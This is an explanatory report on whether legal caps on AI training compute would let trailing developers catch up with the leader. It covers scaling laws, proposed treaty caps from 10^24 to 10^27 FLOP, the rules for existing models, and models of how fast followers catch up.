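# Hard caps on training compute and the convergence of frontier AI developers

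## What a cap on training compute is, and why it might level the field

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that researchers write them as powers of ten, and 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros. A hard cap is a legal limit on training compute. Under a hard cap of 10^26 FLOP, nobody may use more than that to train a model, whatever precautions they take. Proposals to pause or slow AI development by treaty often include such a cap.

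Such a cap might also change who competes with whom. The leading developer would reach the cap and stop increasing its training compute, while developers further back could keep increasing theirs until they reached it too. On this argument, a cap meant to restrain AI would leave many developers level with one another instead of one or two clearly ahead. Whether that is right depends first on who can afford compute and how much it improves a model's capabilities.

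### What more compute buys

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude, credits this second stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Training compute includes the computation used in both stages.

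The usual measure of pretraining is the loss, a number for how badly the model predicts text. Lower is better. Loss falls with compute along a regular curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version, where C is training compute in FLOP and L is the loss:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, since text is partly unpredictable. The first term is the part that compute can remove. Putting numbers in gives:

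| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.204 | 1.904 |
| 10^25 | 0.143 | 1.843 |
| 10^26 | 0.100 | 1.800 |
| 10^27 | 0.070 | 1.770 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above the floor. Halving that loss takes nearly 90 times the compute. The coefficients come from experiments published in 2022, so the table shows the shape of the curve, not the loss of any current model. The curve was so valuable to companies because it was regular. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that a developer could roughly forecast a model's performance from its inputs, and that loss tracked usefulness on practical tasks well enough to justify very large investments.

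Loss is an imperfect guide to a model's abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, yet GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a composite capability index, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Reinforcement learning accounts for much of that gap. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that this reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Two models trained with nearly the same total compute can therefore have quite different abilities.

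The curve also shifts with algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods and data that lets a developer reach a given capability with less training compute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Under the formula above, steady growth in compute brings smaller and smaller falls in loss, so it could not have produced this acceleration alone.

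### The largest runs, and who can pay for them

OpenAI trained GPT-1 in 2018 with about 1.8 × 10^19 floating-point operations (FLOP). Its GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, took nearly 10^27, some fifty million times as many, according to New York Times figures that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI*. The largest run in Epoch AI's published summary of findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25.

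Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is a doubling every 5.2 months and roughly a 10,000-fold increase in all. Developers rarely publish totals, so Epoch AI has to estimate them. Where it knows a model's size and the amount of training data, or how many chips ran for how long, it calculates the compute from those. Otherwise it works backwards from benchmark scores. When it tested that method on models with known totals, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With errors that large, a claim that one developer's run was 50% larger than another's is often unreliable.

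Few organisations can pay for runs of this size. The most advanced models each cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Epoch AI's newer trends page shows training costs growing 3.5-fold a year. The training run is also only part of the cost. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to a November entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

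The hardware is as concentrated as the money. At the end of 2025, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. If the data centre's chips do useful work 40% of the time, they can perform 10^27 operations in about 19 days. A developer with a hundredth of the capacity would need more than five years for the same run.

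### A ceiling differs from a threshold for duties

Several laws already set thresholds for training compute, measured in FLOP, that trigger safety duties but do not cap compute. The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must then evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, as Caputo sets out. A provider that meets these duties may still train at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act similarly use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which developers owe safety duties.

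By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A hard cap at that level would have forbidden all of them, whereas the European rule only places duties on their developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects that the threshold will cover between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. The levelling argument doesn't apply to a rule like this, because the leader has to spend some time and money on compliance but can still train a bigger model the next year.

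*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues at length that compute gives a rough indication of a model's loss, capabilities and risks, which is why lawmakers chose it for these thresholds. The same reasoning applies to caps. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, another form of the loss, and commit to "common limits" that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. The same day, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split each word into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece and makes a naive comparison misleading. Compute avoids this problem because a count of operations does not depend on how a company splits up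 its text.

### The argument, premise by premise

Here, the leader is the developer (or country) with the most capable model, and a follower is one behind it. A cap binds a developer when it prevents a training run the developer would otherwise do. A cap of 10^28 FLOP would bind nobody today. If the largest runs use about 10^27 FLOP and keep growing fivefold a year, the cap would begin to bind in about 17 months.

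Developers may tend to converge somewhat even without a cap. Gundlach and colleagues modelled one developer whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year and another that spends $1,000 on every model, forever. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The gap in loss between them widens for some years and then shrinks, because the big spender's extra compute brings the diminishing returns shown in the table above. Among models of similar price to run, performance has been closing on the best available, but the researchers call the data on training budgets inconclusive. They are also unsure that the model holds once AI systems train on data they generate themselves. A cap would act more directly, by stopping the growth in the leader's training compute outright, so followers would not have to wait for diminishing returns.

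The argument that it would level the field needs five premises. Each of them can fail.

1. The cap binds the leader first. This holds if the most capable model comes from the largest run, and it need not. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that pushed the frontier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch AI's capability index only weeks before, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, however. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum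 LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov observed that the statement is consistent with the Fable models having used more, and he guessed at 3 × 10^26 for the first of them. If he is right, a cap of 10^26 would still have caught the leader. If he is wrong, it would have caught OpenAI and let Anthropic through.

2. Followers keep rising. The rule has to permit it, to begin with. The argument assumes a common ceiling, one level for everyone, so that those below may climb to it. A freeze in place, which holds each developer at its present level, would preserve the gaps. Followers also need chips, and some countries are very short of them: Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, by Epoch AI's estimate. And if a follower has been learning from the leader's published methods and imitating its models, it may slow down when the leader does.

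3. Enough followers can afford a run at the cap. Time is on their side here. Chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, so at that rate the hardware cost of a run of fixed size halves about every 1.7 years. Epoch AI also reckons that most of the world's AI compute is probably in use outside the top frontier developers, which means that a good deal of hardware exists for others to rent or redirect. But the level of the cap matters more than either fact. A cap close to today's largest runs would let a few rich companies draw level with the leader and keep everyone else out, and the "level field" would have perhaps half a dozen players on it.

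4. Little else separates developers who train at the cap. The same number of operations gives the same capability only to developers with similar data, methods and reinforcement learning, and the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 suggests how much the last of these can add. A cap on each training run also leaves research alone. Kaplan, in 机器之心's account, calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments and synthetic data consume so much of it. A company with a hundred times its rival's chips could spend them all on finding better ways to use its permitted 10^26 FLOP.

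5. The cap keeps its force. With algorithmic progress, a fixed number of operations buys more capability every year, so a ceiling on compute is a ceiling on capability only for a while. Kaplan goes further. He thinks that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any one run, even with no limit on the speed of its research. In that case a cap at 10^26 would bind nobody who mattered, and the leader could pull away underneath it. Falling requirements make evasion easier too. backslashN took McCandlish's disclosure as bad news for agreements that depend on inspectors watching large computing clusters, since a secret project could make do with a cluster too small for anyone to be watching.

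## The caps that have been proposed, and whom each would bind

Published proposals for a hard cap range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Every leading developer is already far over the lowest cap, while OpenAI's largest run only just reaches the highest. Whether anyone catches up under a cap depends on where the cap is set and on what happens to models that already exceed it, which gets less attention.

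### From a magazine article to draft treaties

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought this far too little. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for shutting down all large clusters of AI chips and all large training runs. The moratorium was to be "indefinite and worldwide" (quoted in Data Center Dynamics, *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*). Yudkowsky also wanted a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, lowered over the years as training became more efficient, but he did not give a figure for it. He might have allowed one exception, for AIs trained only on problems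 in biology, but would have dropped it if it complicated matters.

Later that year, Andrea Miotti, of the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group Control AI, proposed a specific figure for a global cap in *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023). The figure was 10^24 FLOP, which he described as around the size of ChatGPT. He then drafted the legal text in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). The cap was already below the frontier when he proposed it, since GPT-4 was on the market and, by Epoch AI's estimate, had taken 21 times as much compute to train.

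Several more detailed plans followed in 2025. In November, MIRI's governance researchers published a full draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which keeps Miotti's figure of 10^24 FLOP and adds a system of inspection. It has much in common with *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a cap a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, and a limit on how fast a finished system may run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes how a "Compute Pause Button" would work but doesn't set a threshold. It mentions 10^25 FLOP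 only as a figure that others have used, and proposes that a panel of experts revise whatever threshold governments choose.

| Proposal | Cap on a new training run | Compared with GPT-6 Astra (nearly 10^27) | Models already above the cap | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 | About 1,000 times smaller | States ban their use and possession | States that join, with an international research body to follow |
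| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | About 1,000 times smaller | Still usable, with at most 10^23 of further training | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 10^24 | About 1,000 times smaller | The same limit of 10^23 on further training | All states that join; others lose access to AI chips |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | About equal | No deployment | The United States first, then an international agreement |
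| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | Depends on the level chosen | The plan targets new training | Worldwide, through control of chips |

The low and high caps are meant to do different things. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model, and that a cap set too high could end in catastrophe. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. They therefore chose a level they believed was safe with 2025 methods, with some margin for better ones. They describe 10^24 as slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, and give the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at 3 × 10^24, as an example. But DeepSeek-V3 was trained with relatively little compute, so the comparison makes the cap look closer to the frontier than it was. Epoch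 AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from the same summer, used 500 times the proposed limit.

Aguirre's cap has a narrower purpose, to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He concedes that a compute limit, unless quite low, probably won't stop general AI powerful enough to disrupt society. For that he relies on licensing and on strict legal liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. When he chose 10^27, it was larger than any existing training run. In September 2025, forecasters answering the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) were still considering whether anyone would reach 10^27 before June 2027. GPT-6 Astra came close in 2026, so the same cap is now roughly at the frontier.

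### What happens to models that are already too big

Miotti's treaty is the harshest of these proposals. States would prohibit developing, possessing or using AI systems above the cap, for civilian or military purposes. OpenAI would have to withdraw GPT-6 Astra and xAI Grok 4, and neither company could keep copies. The best lawful model anywhere would then be one trained with 10^24 FLOP. This would bring the leaders down to the followers' level, so the followers would not need to catch up.

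Under MIRI's agreement, developers could keep using their old models. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Developers had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them, so anyone could have a copy and a ban on use would be unenforceable. The agreement restricts modification instead. Any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, which may use at most 10^23 FLOP. For GPT-6 Astra, that is about a ten-thousandth of the compute OpenAI has already used to train it.

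This would protect companies that already have large models. OpenAI could keep selling a model trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP, while a rival starting afresh could use only 10^24. Under the scaling formula given earlier, the newcomer's loss above the floor would be almost three times as large if both used the same methods. Scher and colleagues list giving up the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, but their clause on existing models would delay that considerably. No one could train successors to the American models, which would stay ahead until better methods made up for a thousandfold difference in compute. The agreement also restricts research into such methods.

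Aguirre's plan would prohibit training or deploying any model above 10^27 FLOP until an international agreement lifted the cap. No such model existed when he wrote, so the cap bound no developer. It might now bind OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra's reported total is just under the limit, but Aguirre also counts the computation used to prepare the training data and to train any larger model that supplied some of it. If OpenAI used an earlier model to write training material for Astra, his method could put the total above 10^27, and the company would have to take its best product off the market.

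### Who may climb, and with whose permission

In all the draft treaties, states promise to restrain the companies and agencies under their jurisdiction, but developers would still be in different positions.

In *Taking control*, Miotti exempts only the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) from his cap. Scientists from the member countries would work there in a secure facility, studying how to control powerful AI. MAGIC could go beyond 10^24 once it had evidence that doing so was safe, while everyone else would have to stop there. Private developers would end up level with one another and well behind a single public project.

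Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would form the first Executive Council, each with a veto, and might remain its only members. A developer could train freely up to 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and the cap of 10^24, it would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. A follower in India or France would therefore need both countries' agreement to train above 10^22. The book's draft spreads power more widely, with a council of five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A proposed run may go ahead if the agency has not responded within 30 days, though the agency can extend the deadline. Both drafts permit exceptions above 10^24 for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

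The cap would not legally bind countries that refuse to join the treaty. The book's draft presumes that members will deny these countries AI chips and chipmaking machines, which would leave non-members very little hardware with which to approach the cap.

Under Aguirre's proposal, the US government would first ask companies to cease any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would cover companies that are based in the United States, do business there, or use American-made chips. Registration and licensing would follow within about a year, and then an agreement with China and any other country able to make advanced chips. In the first stage, a foreign developer with its own supply of chips could overtake the leading American developers while they waited. Aguirre responds that the US government could lift its pause if other countries declined to take similar steps.

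MIRI now also describes a gradual route in its *Summary* (2026). The United States and China first track their own AI chips and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Later they notify each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate limits. The early stages have no hard cap, so the leader would have no reason to stop.

### A cap above, at or below the frontier

Three imaginary developers show how much the level matters. Developer A has trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, B with 2 × 10^26 and C with 10^25. Suppose each increases the size of its largest run fivefold a year, which is the industry's recent pace. If C₀ is the size of a developer's largest run today and C* is the cap, the developer reaches the cap after

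t = 12 × ln(C*/C₀) / ln 5 months.

| Cap (FLOP) | A reaches it | B reaches it | C reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | In 17 months | In 29 months | In 52 months |
| 10^27 | Now | In 12 months | In 34 months |
| 10^24 | Already over | Already over | Already over |

With a cap of 10^28, B stays a year behind until A reaches the limit, then begins to close the gap. The cap may still affect behaviour before then, because a developer that expects to reach the limit in 17 months has a reason to spend less on larger clusters and more on research that will help it afterwards.

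A cap of 10^27 is the case that the levelling argument describes. A stops at once, B draws level in compute after a year, and C needs almost three. These times depend heavily on the assumption of equal growth. C would have to keep multiplying its spending while selling an inferior product, and if it managed only a doubling each year, it would need more than six and a half years.

Under a cap of 10^24, none of the three developers in the table could catch up by training with more compute, because all three have already trained above the limit and could not do so again. Their order would then depend on the rule for existing models. Under MIRI's version, A, B and C would keep their places, while under Miotti's all three would drop to the same level. Only developers that have never trained above 10^24 could still move up, and only as far as the cap, which Colossus 2, the giant data centre in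 Memphis, could reach in about 28 minutes.

All three cases rank developers by compute alone. As backslashN pointed out, most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed within 10^26 FLOP, even counting reinforcement learning. If lawmakers base a cap on the single largest run, a leading developer might therefore remain well below it.

### A common ceiling and a freeze in place

Every cap so far has been a common ceiling, though the word "pause" may suggest a freeze in place. A common ceiling requires Cᵢ ≤ C*, with the same C* for every developer i. A freeze in place requires Cᵢ ≤ Cᵢ(0), where Cᵢ(0) is the size of developer i's largest run on the day the rule begins.

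In the earlier example, A has used five times as much compute as B. Under a common ceiling of 10^27, that ratio would shrink to 1 within a year if B kept increasing its compute. A freeze would leave the ratio at 5 even after a decade. According to the scaling formula, B's loss above the floor would then remain about 28% higher than A's unless B found better methods.

Scher and colleagues describe examples of both kinds of rule in arms control. The SALT I treaty of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet strategic missile launchers. START, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads.

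A leading developer would prefer a freeze, while a follower would prefer a common ceiling. A freeze is harder to administer because inspectors would need a reliable record of each developer's past training runs, whereas a common ceiling requires only one number. Developers who expected a freeze would also have a strong reason to complete one enormous run before it began, or to exaggerate the size of an old one.

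None of the proposals in the table is written as a freeze. Even the six-month pause of 2023 was a common ceiling, since developers whose models trailed GPT-4 could have used the six months to catch up to it. But a common ceiling well below the frontier works much like a freeze when it lets old models stay in use, as MIRI's does. The levelling argument is therefore weakest against the strictest plan that governments might realistically enforce, and strongest against a moderate plan like Aguirre's.

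### One run, or the whole research budget

A cap on each training run does not limit how many runs a developer may do. The nuclear precedent that Scher and colleagues cite for their threshold worked the same way. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit each underground test to 150 kilotons, but did not limit the number of tests.

A cap of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP per training run would still let a developer with more compute try far more than a follower could. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the biggest site of late 2025 could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. He expected one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Each run would use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so all of them would be legal under either cap. A follower with a single small cluster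 might manage one a month.

How much of this research counts towards the limit depends on each proposal's definitions. Suppose a developer trains 100 trial models with 10^25 FLOP each, discards them, and uses what it learned to train a final model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP. It has used 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP in total, but Aguirre would count only the final model's 9 × 10^26, because he excludes trials that people have examined and discarded. Scher and colleagues count large searches over training settings as part of a training run. On a plain reading, a search of 1,000 trials at 10^22 FLOP each would count as 10^25, ten times their limit of 10^24.

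Aguirre is stricter about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If a follower spends 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a model that learns from a rival's model of 9 × 10^26, he adds the two together to get 1.1 × 10^27, so the follower has broken the cap without doing a large run. This would close off one of the ways to catch up with less compute. It would also constrain a leader that trains each new model on material from the last, because the earlier computation still counts unless a person has significantly changed the material.

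The proposals define an operation differently. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, although developers now mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. If an inspector converted in proportion to the number of bits, a developer could do four times as many 8-bit operations as 32-bit ones under the same cap. Scher and colleagues avoid this by converting to 16-bit operations or counting the operations actually done, whichever gives the higher total.

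A limit on the whole budget would instead, in its simplest form, allow each developer a fixed number of FLOP a year for experiments and final runs together. None of these proposals sets such a limit, but Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a tool that could enforce one. Under offline licensing, each chip may perform a fixed number of operations and then slows down or stops until its owner gets a new licence. An authority that licensed all of a company's chips could control everything the company did with them. They estimate that firmware updates could add offline licensing to existing chips within about a year, although a well-resourced owner might break it.

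The authority would then have to distinguish research from serving customers, because the same chips do both and a limit on research would otherwise shut down products too. In September 2026 Epoch AI launched a public database, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and running their models. These estimates come from outside the companies, and a legal limit would need audited figures.

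Aguirre's second limit would cap the speed of any AI system in use at 10^20 operations a second, roughly the full output of 100,000 H100 chips. Because the cap applies to each system, a company could still own many times that number of chips and use them for separate experiments.

### The turn to pacing in 2026

During 2026 public debate moved from caps towards "pacing", or managing how fast the most capable models improve. Employees of AI companies issued an open letter on the subject. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September, and rival companies responded. President Donald Trump rejected the idea. The White House Accord of 29 September provides for audits but doesn't limit how fast models may improve.

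The accord is therefore not a hard cap. Like the laws that attach duties to a compute threshold, it leaves the leader free to train larger models. The letter and the essay are policy arguments and bind nobody. Pachocki's "common limits" on perplexity are closer to a cap, although companies would adopt them voluntarily. If the companies complied, such limits might equalize them more than a compute cap would, because a developer with better methods would reach the agreed perplexity with less compute but would still have to stop there.

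A cap could instead limit how fast training compute grows. If every developer could at most double its training compute each year, and A and B both did so, A would still have five times as much as B at the end of every year. Developers would converge only if the rule slowed the leader more than the followers.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, has proposed setting limits as shares of compute rather than as fixed ceilings in FLOP, so the permitted amount grows with the stock of chips. The effect on competition depends on what the share is taken from. If each developer may devote a fifth of its own chips to research, one with a million chips may use 200,000 and one with 100,000 may use 20,000, so the leader keeps its tenfold advantage. If every developer instead receives an equal share of a common pool, that advantage disappears as soon as the rule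 takes effect, without the follower having to buy any chips.

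## How long followers take to catch a leader that has stopped

### Counting compute alone

Suppose the leader has reached the cap and a follower's largest run is a tenth of it. If the size of the follower's largest run grows fourfold a year, the follower reaches the cap after ln 10 / ln 4 ≈ 1.66 years, or about 20 months. The answer changes a good deal with the starting point and the growth rate:

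| Follower's largest run today | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Growing fourfold a year | Growing fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the cap | 9 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| A tenth of the cap | 30 months | 20 months | 17 months |
| A hundredth of the cap | 60 months | 40 months | 34 months |

The compute used in the industry's largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. A follower that grows faster than that must take a larger share of the world's new chips every year.

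Training compute is a poor guide to how far behind a follower's models are, though. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If its training compute grew fourfold each year, Moonshot would take 3.7 years to reach a cap of 10^27 FLOP. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier, scored 150 with perhaps 11 times as much compute, and Grok 4 scored 147 with about 86 times as much. The margins of error overlap, so the three models were roughly level.

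Moonshot was years behind in compute but only months behind in capability. Counting compute alone therefore overstates how long a follower needs to match a model the leader has already built, because the follower trains later, with better methods, and can learn from the leader's model.

### When the leader halts completely

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower's speed as a + δG, where G is the gap between the leader's capability and the follower's, each expressed as a single number. The follower's own research moves it forward at speed a. Diffusion, the progress it gets from the leader's work, closes a fraction δ of the gap each month, so the follower can borrow more when the gap is larger.

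Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

If the gap was G₀ at the moment of the halt, then t months later it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower has caught up when G(t) reaches zero. Solving for that moment gives the catch-up time T:

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

Here u is the ratio of a follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. A follower with a u of 4 gets four times as much progress from the leader as from its own work.

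The raw lead, R, is how many months ago the leader stood where the follower stands now. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, both were moving at a + δG₀, so the leader needed

R = G₀ / (a + δG₀) months

to cover the distance between them. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead leaves only u:

T / R = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

For a follower that borrows almost nothing, the ratio is close to 1, so a follower six months behind needs about six months to catch up. The ratio rises with u.

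Take a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve. The ratio is 2, which requires a u of about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies u / (1 + u), or 80%, of the follower's progress when the leader halts, and closes about 13% of the gap each month. The rest of the chase follows from the equation:

| Months after the halt | Gap remaining | Follower's speed, compared with its speed at the halt | Share of progress from diffusion |
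|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 59% | 67% | 70% |
| 6 | 31% | 45% | 55% |
| 9 | 12% | 30% | 33% |
| 12 | 0% | 20% | 0% |

A leader that halts with a six-month lead stays ahead for more than six months, because the follower slows down as it catches up. At the halt, the follower is progressing as fast as the leader was, but four fifths of that speed comes from borrowing from the leader. The follower has less left to borrow as the gap closes, and by the end it progresses only through its own research, at a fifth of its original pace.

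The six-month lead and twelve-month catch-up time are judgments that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need approximately a year to catch up if the United States halted. The 80% figure for diffusion's share of the follower's progress follows only if both judgments are right. With the same twelve-month catch-up time, a raw lead of four months would imply a share of 94%, and one of eight months would imply 58%. The formula does not independently support the one-year estimate, because that estimate is one of its inputs.

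A constant research speed is also a simplification. In Gan's fuller version, research speeds up as compute grows and as better models help with the work. Fitted to the same two guesses, that version gives nearly the same share for diffusion, 81%. Unlike the simple formula, it also gives a catch-up time of 4.4 months instead of 12 for a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader. A year is therefore probably much too long an estimate for rivals with similar budgets, such as the leading American companies.

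### When the leader only slows down

A cap on training runs would not bring the leader to a complete halt. Its researchers could go on looking for better methods, so its models would keep improving at some lower speed, v. The gap then moves towards

G* = (v − a) / δ

If v is at least as large as a, the follower never overtakes the leader. If v is smaller, G* is negative, and the follower eventually passes the leader unless the leader reaches its goal first.

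In the worked example, the follower's own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's former speed, so a leader that slows down must stay above that speed to keep its lead. A leader that slowed to half its former speed would stay ahead indefinitely, with the gap settling at 37% of its original size. That smaller lead would last less than seven months if the leader later stopped altogether. A leader that slowed to a tenth of its former speed would lose its lead after about 16 months.

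The threshold is even lower in Gan's fuller model. A leader that normally uses half its compute for capability research could cut that to about 0.9% of its compute, and the follower would still never pass it. This result depends on two strong assumptions: that at equal capability the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full pace, and that research speed rises with the square root of research compute. The threshold would be considerably higher if the follower were better equipped.

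These results matter more to the levelling argument than the catch-up time does. Followers draw level only if the leader progresses more slowly under the cap than they can through their own research. Otherwise the gap narrows and then holds steady.

Gan's model also lets the follower keep going after it catches up. The model is part of a study of whether two rival powers could monitor a pause, where the danger is that one side secretly continues. Under a common cap, the follower also has to stop increasing its training compute when it reaches the cap, so it can catch up with the leader but cannot pull ahead by training a larger model. If its methods are worse than the leader's, it will reach the cap with a weaker model and will need better methods to close the rest of the gap. The formula underestimates how long such a follower takes, because part of the research speed a came from larger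 training runs and disappears at the cap.

### What followers borrow, and which sources dry up

Gan's δ combines several channels. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines most of them separately to see whether they let developers with a tenth of the compute keep up with the frontier. This matters in practice for Chinese companies, since in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined.

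Copying methods is the oldest way for followers to catch up. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system within seven months, knowing only the outline of the design. It scored 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for the original. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors had their own. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, perhaps a tenth of what o1 took. Much of the help comes from learning that something can work, because other developers then know where to spend their effort.

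Copying has limits. A developer that learns a new method today still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend more on experiments than on final training runs, which they probably would not do if copying were enough. Leaders also copy from followers, especially from those that publish their models.

If the leader halted, followers would keep what they had already learned and could go on studying its existing products. They would have no new breakthroughs to imitate, but they would no longer fall further behind during the three months a training run takes. Under a cap that doesn't restrict research, new methods would keep appearing, and followers could still imitate some of them unless companies became more secretive as methods became their main advantage.

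Researchers who change employers also take knowledge with them. They move in both directions between leaders and followers, and leading companies pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. A halt might send ambitious researchers to companies that were still allowed to grow, though nobody has evidence about this. The knowledge they took from a halted leader would become outdated, since the leader would not be adding to it.

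Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is probably the most powerful legal way for a follower to learn from a leader, although developers often forbid it in their terms of use. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using around 4 billion tokens (word fragments). Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might amount to 100 billion tokens.

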